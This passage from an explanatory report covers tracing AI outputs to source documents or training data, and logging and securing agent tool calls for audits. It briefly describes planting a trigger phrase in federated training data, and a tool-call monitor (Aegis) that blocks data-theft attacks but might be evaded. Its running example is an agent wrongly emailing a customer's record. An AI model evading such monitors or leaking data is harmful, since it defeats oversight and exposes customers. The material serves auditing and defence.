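Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods for distinguishing claims a model draws from its training from claims based on the documents. They report each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random claim from training as more suspicious than a random claim from the documents, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the method measures | AUROC |
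|---|---|
| Probability of the disputed token, with and without the documents | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Contribution of individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the documents support the claim | About 0.5 |

The disputed token, the finest unit, works best for checking whether the model relied on the document, because longer spans dilute the evidence with words that are easy to predict with or without the document. In "The bridge opened in 1932", only the year shows whether the model relied on it.

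An AUROC of 0.79 is still too low to accuse a model of ignoring its sources. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims came from training, close to the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest came from the documents. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the claims from the documents, or 92 claims, would correctly flag about 36 of the 82 from training. Nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

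Abbas and colleagues point out that the best method mostly measures what the model could have answered without the documents. A model may have learned a date in training and still have taken it from the document it was given. They conclude that separating what a model learned in training from what it used in its answer remains an open problem.

### Looking inside the model

Other methods use the model's internal calculations, such as attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses these weights to trace text to sources that can be sentences, words or single tokens. It also covers the "thoughts" that some models write before answering, since a claim may come directly from a thought and only indirectly from a document.

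Another approach compares internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. If the representation of "third" in the report closely resembles that of a token in the memo, the method links the two. Hirsch and colleagues compared this with prompting a language model to find the supporting span. When both methods had to search whole documents, the spans found by the internal method supported 13% of facts in summaries and 18% in answers, as measured by AutoAIS, compared with 50% and 65% for prompting. When another system had already narrowed the sources to short passages, the internal method reached 38% for answers but stayed at 13% for summaries. The internal method seems to need a small search area, and it often fails even then.

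Researchers can also combine removal with internal measurements. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It then looks for the components that respond most when the most important sentence is removed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the relevant attention components were mainly in the later layers. Finding these components helps researchers understand how models use documents, but an auditor needs to know which sentence mattered, and the removal step already estimates that.

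Internal methods require access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a model such as Claude or GPT don't have. Removal tests need less access, but they require the probability the model assigns to a chosen answer, which some providers don't reveal. The company could instead run the agent many times with and without the memo and count how often it writes "by a third". If the phrase appears in 18 of 20 reports with the memo and 3 of 20 without it, the memo clearly has an effect.

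To rerun the agent under the original conditions, the company must have saved the exact prompt, the version and order of every document the agent read, and the model's version and settings. Checking whether a cited document supports a claim requires only the document and the claim. If the company repeats the run with an empty folder and the agent writes "by a third" just as often, the figure probably came from training, and citing the folder more finely won't show where it originated.

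## Tracing an output to training data

An investigator has two ways to look for the source of "cut returns by a third" in a model's training data. One is to search the data for the same words, which works best on text spans. The other is to estimate how much each training document affected what the model wrote, which usually produces one score per document. Both need the training data, which most developers keep private, so a company that rents its model would have to ask the developer to run the trace.

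### Searching for the same words

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a search tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For one of these models the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes a finished answer and works in five steps:

1. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, and drops any that sit inside a longer match. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
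2. It keeps the rarest matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. A 450-token answer keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for word search, by how well they fit the whole prompt and answer.

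The tool measures a match's rarity by multiplying together each token's share of the training data. Five tokens that each account for one in 1,000 give $10^{-15}$, while ten tokens that each account for one in 20 give about $10^{-13}$, so the shorter match counts as rarer. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but the documents were less relevant. The filter suits a reader who is browsing an answer. An investigator with a question about "by a third" should search for the phrase directly, because step 2 would probably discard such common words.

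A 450-token answer contains about 100,000 possible stretches of text, too many to compare one by one with trillions of tokens. The tool instead uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The longest match for the text starting at any token in the answer is next to where that text would fall in the index, so the tool needs only one lookup per token and can run the lookups at the same time. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds.

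Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused or supports the answer. In one of their examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool retrieves ten documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from a page that words it differently.

### Why short matches are common and long ones break

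Short phrases are common in a large collection of text. Suppose five tokens each make up 1% of the training data. Even if all 4.6 trillion tokens were shuffled, those five would appear together in a given order about 460 times, and real phrases are far more common because some words tend to occur together. In the shuffled data, a given sequence of ten such tokens would have about a one in 20 million chance of appearing even once. A long match is therefore much better evidence than a short one that two texts are related.

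A single changed token breaks an exact match. If someone changes 5% of the tokens in a text at random, a 7-token stretch has a 70% chance of surviving intact, a 30-token stretch 21%, and a 60-token stretch 5%.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on code, where programmers and models often rename variables and functions to fit a new project. The researchers cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and gave each frequently used name a 20% chance of being replaced by a random string. They then used OLMoTrace to search for each fragment's source. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each search 100% if the right source comes first, 50% if second, 33% if third, and so on, then averages the scores.

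HybridSourceTracker's developers compared it with OLMoTrace. HybridSourceTracker uses a language model to pick 100 similar code snippets, then ranks them by their fingerprints. To make the fingerprints, it strips out spaces and comments, cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, and keeps a sample of the pieces' hashes. Renaming a variable changes only the pieces that overlap its name, so the original and renamed versions still share many fingerprints.

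| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 120 | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace was ahead with 7-token fragments, slightly behind at 15 tokens and far behind from 30 upwards. A 7-token fragment contains about two names on average and a 60-token fragment about 16, so longer fragments are much more likely to include a renamed one. Each renamed word splits the match, leaving short pieces that many other files also contain. OLMoTrace's score still rose with length, so renaming weakens exact matching but doesn't make it useless.

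The gap may be slightly overstated, because HybridSourceTracker's scores seem to come from a test that renamed words in only half of the fragments, while OLMoTrace's come from renamed code throughout. But this can't explain most of the gap, since Gurioli and colleagues' system lost only 4 points when they raised the chance of renaming from 10% to 60%. More importantly, the fragments came straight from the files, not from a model. The test measures how well each system finds the source of lightly edited code, but a model may blend many sources or rewrite one more thoroughly.

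Even a correct match does not establish that the model memorised the source or that the reuse is plagiarism. Gurioli and colleagues distinguish both questions from finding a possible source. Whether reuse is plagiarism can depend on the licence and on whether the user gave credit.

### How influence scores work

If the model learned the packaging claim from a trade magazine article that worded it differently, a search for matching words will miss the article. The most direct test of whether the article mattered would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the claim disappears. Doing that for each of billions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

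*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes the question as how a model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to its training data. That paper, from 2023, applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The estimate for a document $d$ and an answer $q$ is

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

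Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. Its gradient $\nabla L$ is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The score measures how far learning the document would push the parameters toward making the answer more likely.

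Suppose a model had only two parameters and we ignore $H$. If the gradient for "third" is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient for a trade magazine article is $(3, 0)$, the score is $2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 0 = 6$. For another article with gradient $(1, 2)$, the score is $2 - 2 = 0$, so learning it would neither help nor hurt.

The document's gradient is itself a sum of parts, one for each token position, so its score is also a sum:

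$$\tau(d,q) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau_t(d,q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The $1/T$ appears because a document's loss is usually an average over its $T$ tokens. If $s_t$ is a token's score before that division, the document's score is the average of its token scores.

The score $s_t$ can depend on earlier words, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token from the training data. By the time a model reaches "third" in "new packaging cut returns by a third", its internal state already reflects "packaging" and "returns", so a high score at "third" may depend on those words too. Readers can use token scores to find where in a document to look, but not to determine which words the model needed.

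Influence functions have a mixed record on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that they performed poorly in most of the settings tested. They attributed this to errors in approximating $H$ for such large models and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

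### How averaging hides the evidence

Averaging token scores across a document dilutes the result when only a few of its words matter. Suppose a 500-token article contains the packaging claim. Five of its tokens score 10 and the other 495 score 0, so its average is $50/500 = 0.1$. A second article discusses returns in a similar style but never mentions the claim. Each of its tokens scores 0.2, so it outranks the real source. Averaging only the top five tokens of each article gives the real source a score of 10 and the second article 0.2.

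In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. Their benchmark, CATT, uses invented facts so that the source of each fact is certain. In one task, an invented function always returns the same invented value. In the other, a rule sends objects to one of two queues, for example luggage to Birch if it has a red strap and otherwise to Cedar. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on documents that state these facts, then asked it about them in wording that none of the documents used.

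Their main measure is again a form of recall. If 50 documents state a fact, it is the share of those 50 that a method places among its top 50. In the function task, with 50 facts, the number of documents per fact made a large difference:

| Method | One document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, which compresses the gradients | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC, which approximates $H$ | 0.70 | 0.45 |

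The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. The model had learned the facts, and with 50 documents per fact it answered every test question in this task correctly. BM25, the simple word search, also did well because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

Part of the fall in recall may have come from the model training on each document fewer times. Yu and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. The practical problem is the same either way, since a fact often appears in many places in real training data, and a model may train on each of them only a few times.

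Next they added a lookalike for every real document. Each lookalike copied the wording of the test question and ended with the right value, but was about a different function. TRAK's recall then fell to almost zero, regardless of how many documents there were per fact.

To recover the evidence, they made two changes. One was to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The other was to replace the standard loss, $-\ln p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token. The two gradients are related by

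$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The standard loss therefore shrinks the score of any token the model predicts confidently. If the predicted probability $p$ is 0.5, the score is halved, and if $p$ is 0.99, only 1% of it remains. A model that has learned a fact well is often confident about the token that states it, so the most useful evidence gets a score close to zero. The log-odds loss removes this factor of $1-p$.

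The clearest result is for Grad-Dot, a simple method that multiplies the gradients and leaves out $H$. With 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and the lookalikes included, its recall was:

| Tokens counted | Standard loss | Log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Each change helped on its own, but only the combination found every document. Across six methods and all settings, the combination raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average. In one document from the queue task, the standard loss scored the names of the objects highest, and it ranked that document 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, the words that name the queue scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

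Yu and colleagues also tried the changes on an existing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, with a more direct test of influence. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy dropped. A larger drop means the removed documents mattered more. With the most documents removed, the log-odds loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot.

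Counting only the top ten tokens made little difference there, at most six points in either direction. The benefit of the log-odds loss therefore seems fairly general, while selecting tokens helps mainly when the evidence is concentrated in a few words. Investigators don't know in advance how concentrated the evidence is, and they have no known correct answers to help them choose the number of tokens. In the example above, any number below 250 would rank the two articles correctly, but the margin shrinks as the number grows.

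Counting the top tokens could also favour long documents, because a book is much more likely than a paragraph to contain ten high-scoring tokens by chance. CATT barely tests this, since the documents that state its facts are all of similar length. Its answers are also single tokens, so it can't show how well the changes work for a whole sentence like the packaging claim.

### Form, content and disagreement between methods

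The lookalikes in CATT suggest a broader weakness in gradients, which respond strongly to the form of a text. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated form from content by rewriting each of five question sets, including trivia, school mathematics and computer code, in seven answer formats. These included true or false, a choice from A to D, and JSON, a structured data format.

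They then compared the gradients, after correcting for noise, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Questions from different subjects with the same answer format scored about 0.4. Questions from the same set with different answer formats scored about 0. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and from early in training to the finished model.

The bias also affects which data developers choose for training. LESS uses gradients to select examples that should improve a model on a particular test. For a multiple-choice test, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in its selection as in the available data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may improve the test score, so LESS could be working as intended. But then an example's high score doesn't show that it is about the same subject as the test. Their experiment covers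 short question-and-answer examples rather than the web pages and books in a model's main training data, but it is still a reason to check whether the top-ranked articles for the packaging claim discuss packaging or merely contain sentences like "the new system cut costs by a quarter".

Results also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds, based on gradients, the model's internal states, general measures of similar meaning, and shared words. The comparison covered seven base models and five training sets, with 1,000 documents for each combination. Methods of different kinds ranked the documents quite differently, and even the rankings from similar methods often agreed only moderately.

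They also checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods of the same kind were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Among pairs of different kinds, only those pairing a word-based method with a meaning-based one exceeded 65%.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. For example, an article can share many words with the agent's report but have had no effect on the model. Schoenegger and Roth point out that such disagreement allows someone to try several methods and publish the one that gives the answer they want. An investigator should therefore choose the method, like the size of the unit, before seeing the results, and disclose any others tried.

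### Ranking the documents that contain the answer

An auditor may be satisfied with a short list of documents to read, without an estimate of what caused the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test of methods for producing such a list. They trained nine open models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles and rewritten versions of those articles. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and had several methods rank the documents by how likely each was to support the answer.

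The test includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but leave out or change the facts needed for the answer. An anti-document for the returns memo would discuss the new packaging at length without giving the figures. A method that matches only on topic would rank it highly.

A method succeeded if any genuine version of the source was among its top ten documents:

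| How the question was asked | Best existing search method | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five conditions | 37.3% | 52.2% |

When the question was indirect, even the better method missed the source in more than four out of five cases. This matters for agents, which often make claims in the middle of a long task rather than in reply to a direct question. The trained model also learned from thousands of answers whose sources were already known, an advantage investigators rarely have.

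Li and colleagues rank whole documents and don't identify the sentence that supports the answer. They describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, not as proof that the document caused the answer or as a basis for automatically assigning legal responsibility.

### When the unit is a supplier

Some influences have no single source document. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). Their method trains one copy of the model slightly towards a generated text and another slightly away from it, then measures how differently the two copies predict each piece of training data, which can be of any size.

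To check the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues briefly trained the original model on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a model trained on literature, the change was 98% with the top passage and 471% with the top 20. With randomly chosen passages, it was 43% in both cases. They conclude that style usually comes from many passages. An author who complains that a model imitates their style may therefore need a result for their collected works, since no single page would show much.

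Larger units can also suit payment and consent, because a developer typically makes one agreement with a publisher or hospital rather than separate agreements for individual sentences. Grouping by supplier avoids dividing credit between a supplier's near-identical documents.

Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, trace answers to suppliers in federated learning, in which several organisations each train a copy of a model on their private data and a server averages the copies. These organisations are called clients. For each token the finished model writes, ProToken takes the input to a few late layers of the model and calculates what each client's copy of those layers would have produced. The score for client $i$ is

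$$P_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell} \langle h_{i,t}^{\ell},\, g_t^{\ell} \rangle$$

where $h_{i,t}^{\ell}$ is the output of client $i$'s version of layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $g_t^{\ell}$ measures how strongly that output affects the choice of the token. The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Adding up the evidence from each token helps here, as it does in a watermark test, because the differences between clients are small at each token but tend to be in the same direction. In CATT, by contrast, nearly all the evidence was in a few tokens and the rest was noise. A larger unit can therefore strengthen or dilute a signal, depending on how the signal is spread across tokens.

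Gill and colleagues planted a trigger phrase and a fixed refusal to follow it in the data of two out of six clients, so they knew which clients ProToken should name. Across four small models and four subjects, ProToken named one of those two clients 98.6% of the time on average, though individual results ranged from 40% to 100%. With 55 clients, 25 of which had the planted phrase, accuracy stayed above 92%.

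These figures are less impressive than they look because naming any client with the planted phrase counted as correct, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time in the first test and 45% in the second. A fixed refusal that follows a strange phrase is also much easier to trace than ordinary knowledge that several hospitals might have contributed. The method needs a separate copy of the model from each client, and those copies don't exist when a developer mixes all its data in one training run.

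Gill and colleagues suggest that such scores could help divide rewards fairly, but the split would depend on the formula used. ProToken converts the totals into shares with an exponential formula that exaggerates differences. If three clients had totals of 10, 8 and 7, their shares would be 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing a payment in proportion to the totals would give 40%, 32% and 28%. Neither split is obviously fairer, so the parties would have to agree on a formula beforehand. Dividing the credit is also hard if two suppliers provided the same fact, for the same reason that removal tests work poorly when a prompt contains duplicate sentences.

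A model can also be designed for tracing from the start. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) presents one that identifies the stored patterns, or prototypes, that contributed to each token it predicts. The paper leaves linking these prototypes to sources, which could support licensing and royalties, for future work.

A list of the documents used in training and who supplied them settles whether a publisher's articles were used without its consent, regardless of whether those articles affected a particular answer.

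### What each unit can support in an inquiry

| Unit | Copyright | Privacy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text span | The output repeats wording from the training data | A particular address or number was in the training data | The same false statement was in the training data |
| Token score | Which part of a work to compare with the output | Which part of a file to check | Which sentence in a document to read first |
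| Ranked document | Works that a person should compare with the output | Files to check for personal data | Documents to check and perhaps correct |
| Supplier | Who might be owed payment | Whom to ask about permission | Whose data to inspect |

In a copyright inquiry, a long matching span is the most useful evidence because anyone can check it. But a match might come from a quotation or a copy on another website, so it doesn't identify the document the model learned from. Even a word-for-word match doesn't prove that the text was in the training data, since *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can sometimes finish a text that was not itself included.

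Whether a text was "in" the training data depends partly on the unit of comparison. Under one definition, a text counts if it shares any run of $n$ tokens with the training data. A great many ordinary sentences would count if $n$ were five, but if $n$ were the length of the whole text, one changed comma would exclude it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts near-duplicates as training data too, because the model was trained on their content.

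A privacy inquiry often concerns a short but unusual string, such as a home address, which an exact search can find quickly. The search should allow for different spellings and layouts. The company could also try to make the model repeat the address, but failure would be weak evidence that the address wasn't in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* explains that models don't memorise all their training data, and that a given test may not bring out everything they did memorise. For the customer record in the supplier's email, the company should start with the agent's database query. The training data becomes relevant only if the log is complete and shows no step that could have supplied the record.

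For an error such as the packaging claim, a ranked list of documents is a good starting point, and token scores can help a person find the relevant sentence in each one. Suppose the developer finds ten trade magazine articles that say the new packaging cut returns by a third. To test whether the articles caused the error, the developer could retrain a smaller model with and without them and compare how often each version produces the claim. If the version trained without them still produces it, the articles may still have contributed, because another 40 articles that the search missed could contain the same claim.

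## What to record for each tool call

The customer record almost certainly got into the email through something the agent did, so the company needs a log of the agent's actions. Most such logs have one entry per tool call, because an agent affects the world through these calls. A language model can't query a database or send an email by itself, so it writes a request that other software carries out. The company can place a program between the model and that software to check each request, block it or hold it for a person to review, and record what happened. The thousands of tokens the model writes between calls change nothing outside the agent and give the company no similar opportunity to intervene.

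### A complete record for one email

Suppose the company requires a person to approve external emails. A complete record of the email to the supplier might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Call 14 in episode 2291, by the returns agent, version 3.2, acting for employee 118 |
| Tool | The email tool and its version |
| Arguments | The supplier's address, the subject, the full text and the attached report |
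| Result | Accepted by the mail server, with the server's message number |
| Time | Requested at 14:02:07, sent at 14:05:32 |
| Policy decision | Held for approval under version 3 of the external email rule |
| Approval | Employee 118, at 14:05:31, with a hash of the message the employee saw |
| Parent operation | The agent run that employee 118 started at 13:48 |

The log should record the arguments the email tool received, which may differ from what the model wrote if other software edits the request on the way. The result field needs an "unknown" value, since a call that times out may still have sent the email. The log should also record the policy decision even when it was "allow", so that an auditor can tell a call that passed the check from one that skipped it.

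The parent operation shows which run made the call, but not where the text of the email came from. Tracing the text to its source requires links between calls, which are a separate kind of evidence.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Many companies already collect traces of their software to find out why it is slow or failing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for these traces. A trace consists of operation records, each with a start time, an end time and named fields. Records from the same trace share an identifier, and each can include the identifier of its parent record. The project's conventions for generative AI standardise the field names so that different products can read the same trace.

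OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes a record for invoking an agent, which can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, the model it used and the number of tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds records for executing a tool and for retrieving data. In the April 2026 version, the only field required in every tool record is the type of operation, "execute_tool". The tool's name is recommended, as is an identifier for the call if available.

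A conversation identifier connects the messages of one session. It appears in the records for agent runs and model calls but not in the standard tool record, so an auditor would have to find the email through its parent. It also can't replace an episode identifier, because an employee might request three reports in one conversation.

The OpenTelemetry conventions make prompts, model outputs, tool arguments, tool results, search queries and retrieved documents "opt-in", so none of this content is recorded unless someone turns it on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. The setting that controls content capture defaults to "NO_CONTENT" (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content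 elsewhere, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

Opting in may still not record enough, because the standard entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. Such an entry could show that the agent retrieved the returns memo, but not which version or passage it read.

### What a default trace leaves out

With the default settings, the record of the email would contain roughly this:

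| Field | In the default trace? |
|---|---|
| Tool, start and end times, parent operation | Yes, if the software follows the recommendations |
| Agent's name and version | In the parent's record, if available |
| Employee who made the request | No field in the tool record |
| Arguments | No, unless someone switches them on |
| Result | No, unless someone switches it on, though the record shows the type of error if the call failed |
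| Policy decision | No field |
| Approval | No field |

An investigator would learn that the agent used the email tool at 14:05 and that no error occurred, but not who received the email or that it contained a customer's address. Switching on the recording of arguments and results would fill those gaps. The trace would still lack the policy decision and the approval, so the investigator couldn't tell from it whether the agent followed the approval rule. The company can add custom fields for both. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) advises keeping the standard fields alongside custom ones so that general-purpose tools can still read the trace.

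The record might also be missing. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields a sampling program may need to decide which to keep. If the company keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it has no record of this email. Sampling does little harm to an estimate of average speed, but an audit log should keep every call that can affect anything outside the agent.

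Retries cause a similar problem. Holloran explains that the record of a model call should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, or the measured delay will be wrong. For a tool that sends email, the log should also show each attempt. If the first attempt times out after the server has accepted the message, the retry may send it again, and a single record marked "success" would hide the second email.

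### Current status of the conventions

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and its *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only directs readers there. Wang found that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in it still had the status "Development" and that field names could change.

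At least one field name appears to have changed. The field that counts tokens written to a cache has "cache_creation" in its name in the April version and "cache_write" in Holloran's December example. A query for the old name would silently miss newer records, so the company should store the version of the conventions with each trace. The conventions have also grown, and Wang lists newer operations for planning and for running a workflow.

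OpenTelemetry support is spreading but incomplete. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Other agent software may need custom work. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) says that adding the GenAI conventions to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes a test of whether AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the result.

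A company can avoid some of that work by sending all its model traffic through a gateway that keeps the records. But Wang points out that a gateway can record only what passes through it. If the agent reads the shared folder with a tool on its own machine, the gateway has no record of that call.

### Covering an action and being able to reconstruct it

A log can mention every action and still be of little use. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. Let $S_{\text{rel}}$ be the steps that a policy could be about, and let $\widehat{F}(s)$ again be the fields about step $s$ that an auditor can recover from the log. The action coverage rate is the share of those steps about which the log holds anything at all:

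$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{\text{rel}} : \widehat{F}(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}$$

Record fidelity looks only at the covered steps, $S_{\text{cov}}$. If $F_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what step $s$ did, fidelity is the average share of those fields that survive:

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s) \cap \widehat{F}(s)|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s)|}$$

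Suppose the agent's run had five relevant steps: the database query, two file reads, the approval and the email. The default trace covers the four tool calls but not the approval, so coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. If reconstructing a tool call takes four fields (tool, time, arguments and result), fidelity is 0.5, because the default trace records two of them.

| Log | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
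| Default trace | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Default trace with arguments and results | 0.8 | 1 |
| Complete entries for the query and the email only | 0.4 | 1 |
| Complete entries for the query and file reads, half an entry for the email | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| The same log with the email's entry deleted | 0.6 | 1 |

The last two rows show why a company should report both fidelity and coverage. Deleting the worst entry raises fidelity from 0.875 to 1, and only the drop in coverage shows that an entry is missing.

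The fourth row also shows that fidelity, because it is an average, can be high even when an important record is incomplete. The log scores 0.875 but lacks the recipient and text of the one action the supplier complained about. Nian and colleagues let each company set minimum values for both measures and don't suggest any. It would be sensible to set them separately for each tool and require complete records for any irreversible action, such as sending an external email.

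The denominator of the coverage rate includes actions the log missed, so calculating it takes a second record, such as the mail gateway's.

### Protecting the record from changes

Even a complete record is weak evidence if the company could have edited it after the complaint. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
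| 1 | Append-only: the system doesn't allow entries to be deleted or reordered | Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal a change by someone who got around the restriction |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry is tied to the one before it | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3 | Signed: a digital signature covers each entry or batch | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

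In a hash chain, the software calculates the hash of each entry from its contents $r_i$ and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone removes the customer's address from entry 14, the entry's hash no longer matches the one used to build entry 15. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash. Giving the latest hash to an outside party once a day would expose the recalculation, because the rebuilt chain would end in a different value.

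A signature lets outsiders check the log without relying on the company's own system. But if the company signs the log a week after the email, the signature only rules out changes made after signing, so someone could have altered the log during that week. The signing key should also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign anything.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI define fields but don't set a level of protection, so a trace that follows them could still be stored in a database that any administrator can edit.

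### How much checking each call costs

Nian and colleagues use measurements of Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run, to answer the objection that checking and recording every call would slow agents down. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, then hash-chains and signs the record.

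Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so an agent that makes 100 tool calls would lose about one second in a run of several minutes or more. Waiting for a person's approval would add far more delay than the software.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, which included attempts to steal data and to use tools without permission. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The attack result is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a program that misses 6% of real attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking them all. In fact, the researchers selected the attacks, and an attacker who knows how Aegis works could look for something it misses. Some of the researchers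 developed Aegis, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case.

The false positives may matter more in daily use than the delay. At 1.2% per call, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms a day. Staff who deal with that many may start approving calls without reading them.

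Aegis records which component made a call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation. If the returns agent had received its task from another agent, the record might not lead back to the employee.

### Should the log include the agent's reasoning?

People disagree about how much to record beyond the calls themselves. Nian and colleagues would log only actions that a policy could cover, and argue that selective recording limits both cost and intrusion on privacy. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, advises recording more, including the agent's reasoning, the plans it rejected and the influence of retrieved text.

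The narrower approach already covers some rejected plans. If the agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it, the log should include the attempt because it is a tool call. A plan that the agent dropped before making any call would appear only in its reasoning, and it could matter. If the agent wrote that it would include a customer's record as an example of a return, the company would know at once that the disclosure was a misguided choice rather than a fault in the email tool.

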